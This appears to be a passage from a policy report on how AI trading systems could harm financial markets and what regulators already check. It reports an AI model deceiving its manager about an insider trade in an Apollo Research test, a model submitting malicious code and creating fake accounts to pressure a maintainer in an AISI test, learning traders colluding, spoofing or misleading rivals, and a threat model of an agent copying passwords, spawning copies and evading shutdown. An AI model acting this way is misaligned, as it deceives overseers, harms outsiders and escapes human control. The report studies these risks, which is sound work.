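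The harm also depends on the type of AI. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) used AI to simulate investors deciding whether to withdraw from a mutual fund. Investors that learned by trial and error withdrew too much when there was a risk of default, which made the fund more fragile. The language models' forecasts varied more, so their behaviour was less coordinated and harder to predict.

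None of these experiments used the kind of price model that Jane Street or Hudson River Trading trains. Those firms have a strong reason to make different predictions from their rivals, since a prediction that every rival shares earns little. But their models learn from largely the same market records, and outsiders can't tell which influence is stronger. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, found no study that had applied the standard measures of herding to live agent trading.

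### Collusion without an agreement

Traders who know that a share is worth more than its price compete to buy it, which pushes the price up and reduces their profit. They would earn more in total if each bought less, but people who agreed to do this could face prosecution. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether algorithms would do the same without any agreement or communication.

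Their simulated market has two informed traders, who know the true value of a new asset each round. It also has a source of random orders, a group of investors who respond only to the price, and a market maker that sets the price. The informed traders use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Each one keeps a table of scores for the quantities it could trade in each situation, which consists of the last round's price and value and the current value. After each round it updates the score of the quantity it chose:

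new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + ρ × best score in the next situation)

Here α is 0.01, so one result changes a score only slightly. The discount factor ρ (not the correlation above) is 0.95, so future profits count almost as much as present ones. The traders choose mostly at random at first and gradually settle on the quantities with the highest scores. Dou and colleagues ran each version of the market 1,000 times, and stopped a run only when neither trader's strategy had changed for a million rounds.

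They measured collusion as

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

Δ is 0 under full competition and 1 under a perfect cartel. With few random orders, Δ was about 0.75, but the traders' profits were only about 10% above the competitive level, because even a perfect cartel would have earned only about 13% above that level.

The traders reached these profits in two ways, depending on the market. In markets with few random orders and many price-only investors, the price revealed how aggressively the other trader had acted. Both traders normally held back. If the price moved too far, both traded aggressively in the next round, at a cost to themselves, and then gradually returned to holding back. This works as a punishment, although nobody programmed one. When Dou and colleagues removed the last price from the information the traders used, the extra profit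 disappeared, which confirmed the explanation.

Where random orders were large, the traders could learn too little from the price for punishment to work, yet they still limited their orders because of a bias in how they learned. If a trader placed a big order and random orders happened to go against it, it lost heavily, gave big orders a very low score and rarely tried them again. If a big order happened to do well, the trader kept repeating it until the score fell to a realistic level, so only bad luck had a lasting effect. When the researchers forced one trader to place a larger order, it earned more at the other's expense, but the other did not retaliate.

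Dou and colleagues call collusion by punishment "artificial intelligence" and collusion by biased learning "artificial stupidity". Both kinds of collusion made prices less accurate and trading more expensive for everyone else.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, which the Wharton paper itself rules out. This is a fair complaint about the word and matters in court, but less so to a pension fund that pays the worse price.

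A more serious doubt is whether the algorithms could learn fast enough in a real market. The simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At a thousand rounds a second, that is anywhere from less than one trading day to about eight and a half years, and real markets would change in the meantime. Firms can avoid some of the wait by training in a simulated market first, and newer methods may also learn faster. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, a paper first posted in 2023 and since updated, cites work by Frick (2026) in which a modern algorithm reached prices above the competitive level much sooner than Q-learning does, though in a market for goods rather than shares.

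The result also applies only to programs that learn from the profits of their own trades. A model that just forecasts prices, like those at Hudson River Trading, doesn't learn this way. The result is more likely to apply to programs that decide how to split up and time a large order. Dou and colleagues note that American regulators have approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, and *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) studies collusion between programs that execute such orders. The main experiments also had only two informed traders, and adding more reduced the collusion.

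### Breaking rules for profit

A trading program that learns from profit can learn illegal ways of making it. Suppose a firm trains a program in a simulated market where other traders watch the list of waiting orders. By chance, the program places a large buy order, the others raise their prices, and it sells to them and cancels its order. The training software records a profit and makes the program more likely to repeat the sequence. This is spoofing, which is illegal in the United States, but the program receives no penalty for it unless someone has included one in the training.

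*AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a simulation with a similar outcome. A reinforcement-learning trader controlled a language model that posted on an invented social media feed. The trader learned to use the posts to mislead a second trader that bought and sold according to public mood. This raised the first trader's profit by about 50%. The second trader was easy to mislead because it apparently had no way to learn that the posts were unreliable.

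Language models can also break rules without being trained to make a profit. In 2023 Apollo Research had GPT-4 manage a portfolio at an imaginary company. The model received messages saying that the company was in trouble and needed better results, and then a colleague gave it a tip about an unannounced merger. Its manager had made clear that insider trading was unacceptable, but GPT-4 traded on the tip in roughly three-quarters of the runs, and in most of those it gave its manager a false reason for the trade. It did so less often when the researchers removed some of the pressure.

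GPT-4 is long out of date, but newer models have broken rules in more realistic settings. In July 2026, during a test by AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, October 2026) reported that the model attacked just as often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person. When asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less.

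This was a hacking test with the usual safeguards off, so it is weak evidence of how often a model would cheat in a market. But a model that can invent people to influence a programmer could presumably invent investors to promote a share. Lopez-Lira's traders kept to their instructions even when this lost them money, which suggests a partial defence. A firm that fine-tuned a model to maximise profit might weaken that tendency without noticing.

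### Failures too fast for people to stop

The clearest examples of damage from automated trading involve no AI in the modern sense. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and then mostly recovered within about half an hour. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, explained the sequence of events in a joint report that September.

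A mutual fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought some of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves, which increased the volume, so the program sold faster. Other firms' automated systems paused, and buyers disappeared. Some shares briefly traded for a cent. The futures price stopped falling only after the exchange's software halted trading for five seconds.

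Ross and colleagues put the temporary loss at nearly $1 trillion and blame algorithms with similar rules. Regulators give more weight to one badly designed program and the loss of buyers, and economists still disagree about how much that program contributed. In both explanations, each program followed its instructions and the damage came from how the programs interacted.

The failure at Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, was simpler. In the summer of 2012, Knight installed new software on the servers that sent its orders. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician missed one of the eight servers, and that server still contained a function the firm no longer used. When the market opened on 1 August, incoming orders switched that function on.

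Knight was handling 212 customer orders, but the faulty server sent millions, and the firm made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Staff had received automated emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff then removed the new software from the seven good servers, which made those malfunction too. Knight lost more than $460 million, and a rival took it over the following year.

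AI could make such failures more common because firms keep retraining their models. Suppose one software update in a thousand contains a fault as serious as Knight's. A firm that updates its trading system once a month should expect such a fault about every 83 years, but if it installs a retrained model every trading day, it should expect one about every four years. A faulty neural network may also be harder to recognise than an old function on a server, since no single line of code is wrong.

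There are good reasons to doubt that AI has made matters worse so far. The fastest trading still relies on very simple models, and at Hudson River Trading conventional software checks a model's output before any order goes out. Exchanges have added more automatic trading pauses since 2010. Knight's mistake ruined Knight but didn't bring down other firms.

### An agent with money that its owner can't stop

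Several things would have to go wrong for a firm to lose control of a trading agent in a dangerous way. The agent would need permission to run code and send orders. It would have to pursue its goal in ways the firm didn't intend, such as copying passwords or starting extra copies of itself to avoid a spending limit. Some part of it would also have to keep running, with access to an account, when staff tried to shut it down. It could then keep trading or pay for more computing power.

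Recent tests make the early steps credible. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that models acted without authorisation against outsiders' systems during cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI. But nobody has reported an AI agent that kept trading after its owner tried to stop it. The tests also took place at organisations deliberately probing what their models could do, not on a trading desk.

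Thousands of cryptocurrency users have already given AI agents money and let them trade largely on their own. They did so a few months before the founder of the company behind the share-trading contests told Bloomberg in May that nobody yet simply hands a language model money and lets it trade. The users could adjust the limits their agents worked within, and a risk setting outside the model largely determined how much the agents borrowed. Large funds are more cautious. Sury writes that Bridgewater requires a portfolio manager to approve any trade its system suggests.

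A runaway agent at a hedge fund would also depend on other companies. The fund's broker could refuse the agent's orders, and the bank holding the fund's assets could freeze them. An agent that controls its own cryptocurrency wallet faces neither safeguard, so it is probably more dangerous, although the sums are usually much smaller.

### What the official bodies concluded

The main financial watchdogs take these risks seriously, but none has concluded that AI trading already threatens the financial system. In 2026, their most urgent warnings were about cyberattacks.

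The Bank of England went into most detail about trading. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), its Financial Policy Committee warned that firms with similar models could take similar positions and amplify a shock. It also said a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. A year later the committee judged that firms had not yet adopted AI in ways that present systemic risk, according to The Corporate Law Journal's *FPC's April Warning*. But in the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the committee added that the risks are likely to grow, "potentially rapidly", and asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets.

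Members of Parliament had accused the Bank of England of waiting to see what happened. The Bank disagreed, and Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank was running simulations, including tests for herding by AI agents. By July its emphasis had changed. Its half-yearly report, quoted in AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks*, found "a significant increase" in risks from cyber and operational weaknesses and warned that a fall in AI companies' share prices could set off a sharp correction.

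In 2024 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 created to watch for risks that cross borders, listed correlated trading among the main dangers of AI, along with dependence on a few suppliers, cyberattacks and poorly understood models. In October 2025 it reported that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI use and lacked good data. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Risk Catches Eye of Financial Stability Board* (2026) covers a June report in which the FSB called on financial institutions to build safeguards. In August the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, described cyber risk from frontier AI as the "most immediate concern" and, as Martin reports, told firms to prepare for disruption at many companies at once.

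The International Monetary Fund (IMF) examined AI trading in its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024. It expected AI to make markets more efficient in normal times but possibly more volatile under stress. It also thought AI might move more trading to hedge funds and proprietary trading firms, which are harder to monitor than banks. This was the closest any of the three bodies came to the objection's concern about private users. A year later the same publication gave more attention to the high prices of AI-related shares.

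These warnings support claim 2 less than they seem to. A fall in AI shares would hurt investors even if no trading firm used AI. Cyberattacks, the watchdogs' most urgent concern, are a danger to banks, but they depend on abilities that evaluators inside frontier labs already look for, which is a reason to begin with the labs. Only the warnings about correlated and manipulative trading apply to models that a financial firm might build for itself.

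### Which of these harms would a frontier evaluator notice?

The table separates what has happened in markets from what researchers have produced in tests and what remains an argument.

| Harm | Observed in markets | Seen in simulations or tests | Only argued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated trading | Funds with similar holdings lost money together in 2007 | Language models made similar errors and mispriced a share | Private price models are similar enough to cause a crash |
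| Collusion | Among people | Two Q-learning traders earned about 10% more than competitors would | Trading firms' programs already do this |
| Rule-breaking | By people and the programs they wrote | A trader learned to mislead another; GPT-4 traded on a tip | A profit-trained model does it undetected in a real market |
| Failure at speed | The 2010 crash and Knight Capital | No AI example among the studies above | AI makes such failures larger or more frequent |
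| Loss of control | No known case in finance | Agents attacked outside systems | An agent keeps trading against its owner's wishes |

An evaluator checking whether AI systems could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or escape human control, would have a good chance of noticing an agent that evaded its limits. They might also notice a language model that was willing to break rules, because evaluators already test for deception. But they would probably take no interest in a reinforcement-learning trading system that had learned to spoof, since it can't write code or explain how to make a weapon.

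Even a careful inspection of one firm would miss correlated trading, because each firm's model could be accurate and well controlled. Finding it requires comparing models across firms, so Ross and colleagues want audits of whole populations of models. Collusion is just as hard to find by examining a single program, which would just appear to be trading cautiously. Dou and colleagues detected it by running two programs together, disturbing the market and watching how both responded.

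A fault like Knight's is different, because one firm's records would reveal it. An evaluator with the skills METR used to find the monitoring flaws at Anthropic could probably have found Knight's neglected server, but only by working inside Knight and only if the assignment had covered ordinary financial losses.

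## What do financial regulators already check, and what more could they do?

Amodei cites bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees as a precedent for embedded evaluators. American regulators have stationed examiners in the largest banks for decades, but not in hedge funds or proprietary trading firms. They check those firms mainly by limiting their orders, collecting reports on their holdings and studying their trades afterwards. Almost none of this work concerns what an AI model could do beyond the job its owner gave it.

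### How examiners work inside a bank

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, keeps a team of examiners at each of the largest. The Federal Reserve assigns its own teams to the companies that own these banks. An examiner can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. In an ordinary week, an examiner might read a risk committee's minutes, ask a trading desk to explain a loss, and check that the desk's limits match the ones the board approved.

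A bank examiner who finds a fault can issue a "matter requiring attention", a confidential instruction to fix it. If the bank doesn't, its regulator can lower its rating, fine it or restrict its business. Evaluators at AI labs have no such powers. Federal law also lets a bank give its examiners a legally privileged document without losing the privilege in a later lawsuit. A similar rule for AI would ease the labs' worry that whatever they show an evaluator may end up in court.

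Even so, examiners have missed large problems. In 2012 the OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase, roughly eleven times as many as Apollo Research is placing at OpenAI. That year the bank's London traders lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives. In January the bank had adopted a new model for measuring the portfolio's risk, and the reported risk fell by half overnight while the traders' positions kept growing. Senate investigators later found that the bank's regular reports to the OCC had contained warning signs, which the examiners had not followed up.

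At Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, supervisors found many of the problems but didn't make the bank fix them in time. The bank had put its customers' deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Once depositors realised this, they withdrew $42 billion in a day. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

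The review also found that the bank's interest-rate model showed too much risk in 2022, so managers changed the model's assumptions about how long depositors would stay. The reported risk fell, although the bank still held the same bonds. An AI lab could do something similar by raising the threshold at which its monitors report an agent's behaviour.

Examiners who spend years at one bank may also adopt its point of view, which economists call capture. David Beim, a finance professor, concluded in a 2009 report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that its staff were too deferential to the banks they supervised. Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs until the New York Fed dismissed her in 2012, secretly recorded colleagues who seemed reluctant to confront the bank. The New York Fed denied that it dismissed her for being too critical.

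Examiners can also face pressure from their own superiors. In a February 2026 letter, lawmakers asked Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, about reports that she may have removed examiners after bank executives complained (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Safeguards against capture include a rule that senior examiners must wait a year after leaving the regulator before taking a job at a bank they examined. Charnock and colleagues recommend a similar waiting period for AI evaluators.

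American regulators have also been reducing what examiners do. Sweet (2025) reported on new Federal Reserve principles that tell examiners to focus on material financial risks and pay less attention to processes. The Miami Herald's *How Trump's bank regulators are paring back supervision* (2026), a Reuters factbox, lists the main changes at the three federal banking agencies. Examiners may now issue a matter requiring attention only for a material financial risk. For anything less they can make an "observation", which doesn't bind the bank. If a bank's internal audit is good enough, Federal Reserve examiners should accept the internal auditors' word that the bank has fixed a problem.

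According to American Banker's *Fed memo previews big changes to bank oversight*, Federal Reserve staff should also rely first on examinations by other agencies. Banking Dive reports that the Fed planned to shrink its supervision division from 500 people to about 350 by the end of 2026.

The regulators argue, with some reason, that examiners had become preoccupied with paperwork. Silicon Valley Bank failed because of a basic risk even though examiners had issued it 31 findings. But with AI, the early warnings are often about process. An agent with access to far more passwords than it needs has not lost any money yet, so an examiner might be able to offer only an observation. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants the agencies to drop the limits for similar reasons.

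The Federal Reserve has also told staff to stop most horizontal reviews of large banks, in which examiners investigate the same question at several similar banks. Such reviews would have been a natural way to look for correlated trading.

### Why trading firms have no resident examiners

Governments supervise banks closely because the state insures their deposits and lends to them in emergencies, so the public pays when a bank fails. A proprietary trading firm that fails loses its owners' money, and a hedge fund loses the money of its clients, who are mostly wealthy people and institutions.

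The argument is weaker when a firm borrows heavily from banks. In 1998 the New York Fed, alarmed by losses at the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, arranged for 14 banks and securities firms to put $3.6 billion into the fund. Regulators responded mostly by watching the banks that lend to hedge funds, rather than by placing examiners inside the funds.

Trading firms are already regulated. Jane Street's American subsidiaries are brokers registered with the SEC and members of FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, and regulators in Britain, the Netherlands and Hong Kong supervise other subsidiaries. These regulators can visit, demand records and bring cases, but they visit only every year or every few years, whereas an evaluator inside a lab would be based there. In 2024 the SEC tried to make more of the hedge funds and trading firms that deal heavily in government bonds register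 as dealers, which would have brought them more inspections. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down that November.

The main routine checks fall on different firms and examine different things:

| Check | Firms | What firms or regulators examine | General capabilities or goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance | Banks, mainly those with assets above $30 billion | Design, accuracy and monitoring of each model | No; it leaves out generative and agentic AI |
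| UK model risk principles (SS1/23) | Banks that use their own models to calculate capital | Much the same, for AI of any kind | Not directly |
| US market access rule | Brokers with direct access to an exchange | Limits on orders | No |
| EU algorithmic trading rules | Investment firms, including high-speed traders | Testing of trading algorithms and the means of stopping them | Only unintended trading behaviour |
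| Form PF | US hedge fund advisers | Holdings, borrowing and large losses | No |
| EU AI Act's high-risk rules | Lenders; life and health insurers | Data, accuracy and human oversight | Not beyond the intended use |

### Checks on a bank's models

Banks have long documented their models, tested them and had independent reviewers examine them, a practice called model risk management. US regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the subject in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* divides validation into three parts: reviewers judge whether a model's design and data make sense, compare its outputs with actual outcomes, and keep monitoring it in case conditions change. The reviewers need enough independence and standing to get a bad model changed.

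Suppose a bank's model predicts the direction of a price correctly 50.1% of the time. The reviewers would check the training data and whether someone tested the model on data it hadn't seen. Then they would track its accuracy. If the model makes a million independent predictions a day, luck typically moves the daily figure by about 0.05 percentage points, so a fall to 49.9% would be obvious within a day. With 10,000 predictions a day, luck typically moves the figure by about 0.5 points, and the same fall could go unnoticed for months.

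Comparing a model's results with real outcomes is a good way to catch a model that has stopped working, but it is much worse at catching one that works by cheating. If a program learned to spoof, and the reviewers measured success by profit, it would easily pass this check.

The guidance also has little legal force. It is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion of assets. A bank that ignores it will face no supervisory criticism for that alone, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), attributes the changes to 15 years of experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling.

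A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, but the guidance still covers other AI models. It therefore applies to a bank's price model but not to its language-model agents. The frontier AI laws cover the largest general models but not price models, so neither they nor the guidance covers a price model at a proprietary trading firm, which isn't a bank.

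The exclusion left examiners with a gap. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued with the guidance, announced that the agencies would ask banks for information about their use of AI. Without waiting for the results, examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that in September an association of state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examining AI. Anand, Seers and Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, cite six unnamed people who say regulators had further increased their efforts by October.

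The OCC (2026) has since given its examiners a framework for what it calls "Super Intelligence", which includes agents. It covers banks' use of AI in lending, payments, customer service and market activities. Examiners look at whether the bank has defined a system's purpose and permitted use, which decisions need a person, how the bank tests the system, and how it manages suppliers and cybersecurity. This is the closest American regulators have come to examining agents inside financial firms, but examiners start from the use the bank has chosen. An evaluator at a frontier lab would also ask what else the system could do if it acted outside that use.

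People disagree about whether bank examiners need new powers to oversee banks' use of AI. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that they can use the tools they already have. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general want Congress to act, and contrasts this with the federal agencies' decision to keep agentic AI out of their guidance. Examiners could certainly use their general powers to ask about an agent, but it is less clear whether they could do much about the answer under the new limits on formal findings.

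Britain did not make the same exclusion. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, issued its principles, SS1/23, in 2023. They require a list of models ranked by risk, a senior manager responsible for them, sound development, independent validation and a plan for when a model goes wrong. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, describes the principles as neutral about technology but written with AI in mind. The PRA has discussed with banks' chief risk officers how the principles apply to AI, including how well staff can explain a model and whether it has merely memorised its training data.

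A validator working under SS1/23 could ask whether an agent does things outside its task. But nothing directs the validator to test whether the agent can write malicious code or deceive its supervisor, and most banks' validators have never run such a test. SS1/23's principles also don't apply to hedge funds.

### Checks on orders and trading algorithms

The SEC's 2010 market access rule applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange, including many proprietary trading firms. They must have automatic controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look like duplicates or mistakes in price or size. They must run these controls themselves, review them regularly and have their chief executive certify them every year.

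Suppose a trading firm caps its exposure at $50 million, and its price model malfunctions and sends orders for $2 billion of shares. Properly designed software would block the orders once they reached $50 million, whether the model was a neural network, a language-model agent or an old function on a neglected server. The rule was already in force when Knight Capital suffered its loss in 2012, and the SEC fined the firm $12 million for breaking it, so the problem was compliance.

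The rule therefore protects well against an accident at one firm, and it doesn't require any regulator to understand AI. It does little about a program that manipulates prices with orders of normal size, because each order would pass. It also doesn't prevent a crash in which a hundred firms sell at once, each within its limits.

The EU's rules regulate the algorithm itself more closely. Before a firm uses a new trading algorithm or substantially updates one, it must test that the algorithm behaves as intended, keeps working under stress and does not contribute to disorderly trading. Each year it must stress-test its systems at twice the highest message volume it handled in the past six months. It also needs a kill function that cancels all its unfilled orders at once. Regulators can ask for a description of the firm's strategies, limits and tests. Since 2018 these rules have covered high-speed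 traders that trade only their own money.

A firm that retrains its model every day will have to decide which changes count as substantial. It must test every day if all of them do, but if none do, the model could drift a long way from the version the firm tested. The tests also concern trading, so a firm could satisfy them with an agent that was able to break into a rival's servers but had no occasion to do so during the test.

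### Hedge fund reports and rules about customers

Hedge fund advisers send the SEC a confidential report called Form PF. The largest advisers file it every quarter, reporting what their funds own, how much they have borrowed and from whom. If a fund worth at least $500 million loses 20% or more in ten business days, its adviser must generally report that within 72 hours. These figures would help a regulator notice that many funds have bought the same shares with borrowed money. But the form doesn't require advisers to name the AI model that chose the shares, so the regulator could miss that the funds all use the same one.

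US regulators adopted a more detailed version of Form PF in February 2024 and then postponed it three times in 2025, the last time to October 2026. Proprietary trading firms such as Jane Street don't file Form PF because they have no private fund clients.

In 2023 the SEC also proposed a rule on predictive data analytics. It would have required brokers and advisers to remove conflicts of interest when AI or similar technology they used to guide or persuade investors put the firm's interests ahead of the investors'. For example, it would have applied to an app that nudged customers to trade more often because the firm earned a fee on each trade. The industry objected that the definition of technology was broad enough to include a spreadsheet. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others. The withdrawal matters for people who trade through apps, but the rule would not have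 covered a price model that customers never interact with.

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules also aim to stop AI systems from treating applicants unfairly. A lender that uses AI to judge a person's creditworthiness, or an insurer that uses it to assess risk and set prices for life or health cover, must ensure that the system has suitable data, records, accuracy and human oversight. The rules were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for these uses until December 2027 at the latest. Trading is not on the list of high-risk uses.

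### What India's regulator found in Jane Street's trades

A market regulator can sometimes detect suspicious behaviour without access to the model or person behind it. In July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused Jane Street of manipulating the Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares. Jane Street denies this, and the case is unresolved. SEBI's main evidence was a record of who traded what, at which price and when.

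The case concerns options. A put option on an index pays out if the index finishes below a set level, and a call option pays out if it finishes above one. On the day an option expires, a small move in the index can decide whether the option is worth a lot or nothing. The National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) reports that on 17 January 2024, turnover in Bank Nifty options, measured by the exposure they gave, was 353 times turnover in the underlying shares. SEBI's theory is that a firm could move prices in the small market in shares and profit in the large market in options.

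SEBI alleges that Jane Street did this on 17 January in the following steps. (The dollar figures use the exchange rate of July 2025.)

1. Bank shares had fallen sharply at the open. From 9:15 until just before 11:47, Jane Street bought 43.7 billion rupees' worth ($515 million) of the index's shares and of futures on them, which supported the index.
2. Over the same period it bought puts and sold calls. These positions would profit from a fall and were equivalent to betting against 321 billion rupees' worth ($3.8 billion) of the index.
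3. From 11:49 until the close it sold almost all the shares and futures, which pushed the index down.

If the index fell by 1%, Jane Street would lose about 0.44 billion rupees on the shares and futures and gain roughly 3.2 billion on the options. SEBI calculates that the firm made 7.3 billion rupees ($87 million) on Bank Nifty options that day.

SEBI found this day by narrowing down more than two years of records. It calculated Jane Street's daily profit on Bank Nifty options from January 2023 to March 2025 and took the 30 best days. Options expired on 19 of them. SEBI checked those 19 minute by minute, kept 17, and added one day from its earlier review. It alleges the pattern above on 15 of the 18 days and a different one, involving heavy trading near the close, on the other three. SEBI accepts that large profits aren't evidence of wrongdoing and says it relied on the trading patterns.

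The strongest evidence is the scale of the buying. While Jane Street was buying, it accounted for 15–25% of all trading in most of the shares. In one bank's shares it accounted for 23% of trading, and the next biggest trader over the morning accounted for 8%.

SEBI's measure of price impact is less convincing. For each trade, SEBI took the change in price from the previous trade, then added up the changes separately for Jane Street and for everyone else. By this method, Jane Street's share purchases moved the index up by 49,048 points and all other trading moved it down by 49,194. But the index stood at about 46,600 when trading opened. The method counts every small upward step, even if the price dropped back a moment later, so it indicates how aggressively Jane Street bought rather than how far it moved the price.

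In 2025 Jane Street called its trades basic index arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling its equivalent where it is expensive. An arbitrageur would also lose on one side and gain on the other, so the losses on shares don't settle whether the trades were arbitrage. But the options position was 7.3 times the size of the position in shares and futures, far more than Jane Street needed to balance the two.

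At a hearing in October 2026, Jane Street's lawyer argued that the bank shares moved regardless of the firm's trading and sometimes rose while it was selling (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). The firm has also told the tribunal that earlier reviews by the exchange and SEBI found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026).

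Fortune (2025) reports that Jane Street made $4.3 billion trading in India in a little over two years, of which SEBI treated 48.4 billion rupees ($570 million) as unlawful. SEBI barred the firm from the market until it deposited that sum, but by early October 2026 the firm had not resumed trading there. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that the firm wants fuller order records for its defence, including who was on the other side of its trades. SEBI replied that these are irrelevant because it has not alleged collusion. On 21 October the tribunal reserved its decision on the request, so a ruling on the alleged manipulation is probably a long way off.

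This analysis does not depend on whether a trader, a simple program or a neural network chose the trades, so SEBI could also find the same pattern if a reinforcement-learning system discovered it by itself. This is evidence against claim 3 of the objection, that no other authority checks for the harm.

But the method has limits. SEBI began looking only after press reports in April 2024 about a lawsuit in which Jane Street accused a rival of using its secret Indian strategy, and its order came almost 18 months after the January trades. SEBI also treated four Jane Street companies as a single trader. If forty unconnected firms had each done a fortieth of the trading because their models had learned to trade in similar ways, no single firm would have stood out.

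Manipulation cases also often depend on what a trader intended. A regulator can infer a person's intention from messages and testimony, but it would need training records to find out what a firm trained its model to do, since trades alone may not reveal this. SEBI does at least seem able to recognise the pattern when it recurs. In September 2026 it accused two related Indian firms of distorting futures prices to profit on options in smaller shares, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026).

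### AI stress tests

In an ordinary stress test, a regulator describes a bad recession and each bank calculates how much it would lose. An AI stress test would examine how automated systems react to a shock and to one another.

Suppose ten firms each have a price model that would sell 2 million of a company's shares if the price fell 3% in a minute. Buyers will normally take 8 million shares in a minute. Each firm tests its model alone and finds that buyers can easily take its shares. A regulator that gave all ten models the same simulated price feed would find that together they would sell 20 million. It could then lower the simulated price to reflect those sales, run the models again and see whether the selling stopped.

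The Treasury Committee of Britain's House of Commons called for AI-specific tests in January 2026. It wanted the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in financial markets, to prepare firms for shocks that automated systems trigger. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reports that it also asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much senior managers must understand about the AI they oversee. The committee had received 84 written submissions and letters from six big AI and cloud companies, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026).

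On 16 April, the committee published replies from the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026). Replying for the Bank, Breeden agreed that such tests are valuable and described three pieces of work. The Bank is analysing scenarios for AI's effects on the economy and asset prices, adding AI to tests of how firms cope with cyberattacks and breakdowns, and simulating herding by AI agents, work it shares with regulators abroad.

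The simulations might also explore how an agent's objectives could take account of public policy. This is one of the few cases where a financial regulator has considered a trading system's objectives as well as whether it works. A firm could, for example, reward an agent for profit but penalise it for selling into a falling market. A firm has little reason to adopt such a penalty alone, since it would cost the firm money while its rivals carried on as before.

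Breeden did not commit the Bank to testing any firm's own model, which would be much harder. A trading firm would worry that the test could reveal its strategy. A firm that retrains daily would have a different model by the time the regulator published its results. A simulated crash might also be unlike anything in a model's training data, so the model's behaviour in the test could be a poor guide to its behaviour in a real crash. The secrecy problem looks solvable, because each firm could run its model on its own machines and send the regulator only the model's orders.

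The Bank has already done something close to this without models. In an exercise that ended in 2024, about 50 firms, including hedge funds, told the Bank how they would act in the same market shock, and the Bank combined their answers. A modest next step would be to replace some of those written answers with output from the firms' trading systems. American regulators, who have just cut back their horizontal reviews, are less likely to try it.

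### Oversight of AI suppliers

If hundreds of banks depend on one company's AI model, its failure could disrupt all of them at once. Britain has had a regime for such suppliers since the start of 2025. The Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if a breakdown in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA can then set rules for the services it provides to financial firms and require tests and incident reports.

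The Treasury Committee wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, and did not understand why it had been so slow. As of 1 April, when Breeden wrote the Bank's reply, the Treasury had designated none, although its officials were gathering evidence. EU financial supervisors had already named 19 critical technology suppliers in November 2025. Their list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no specialist AI lab. In the US, a 1962 law already lets banking regulators examine some companies that provide services to banks.

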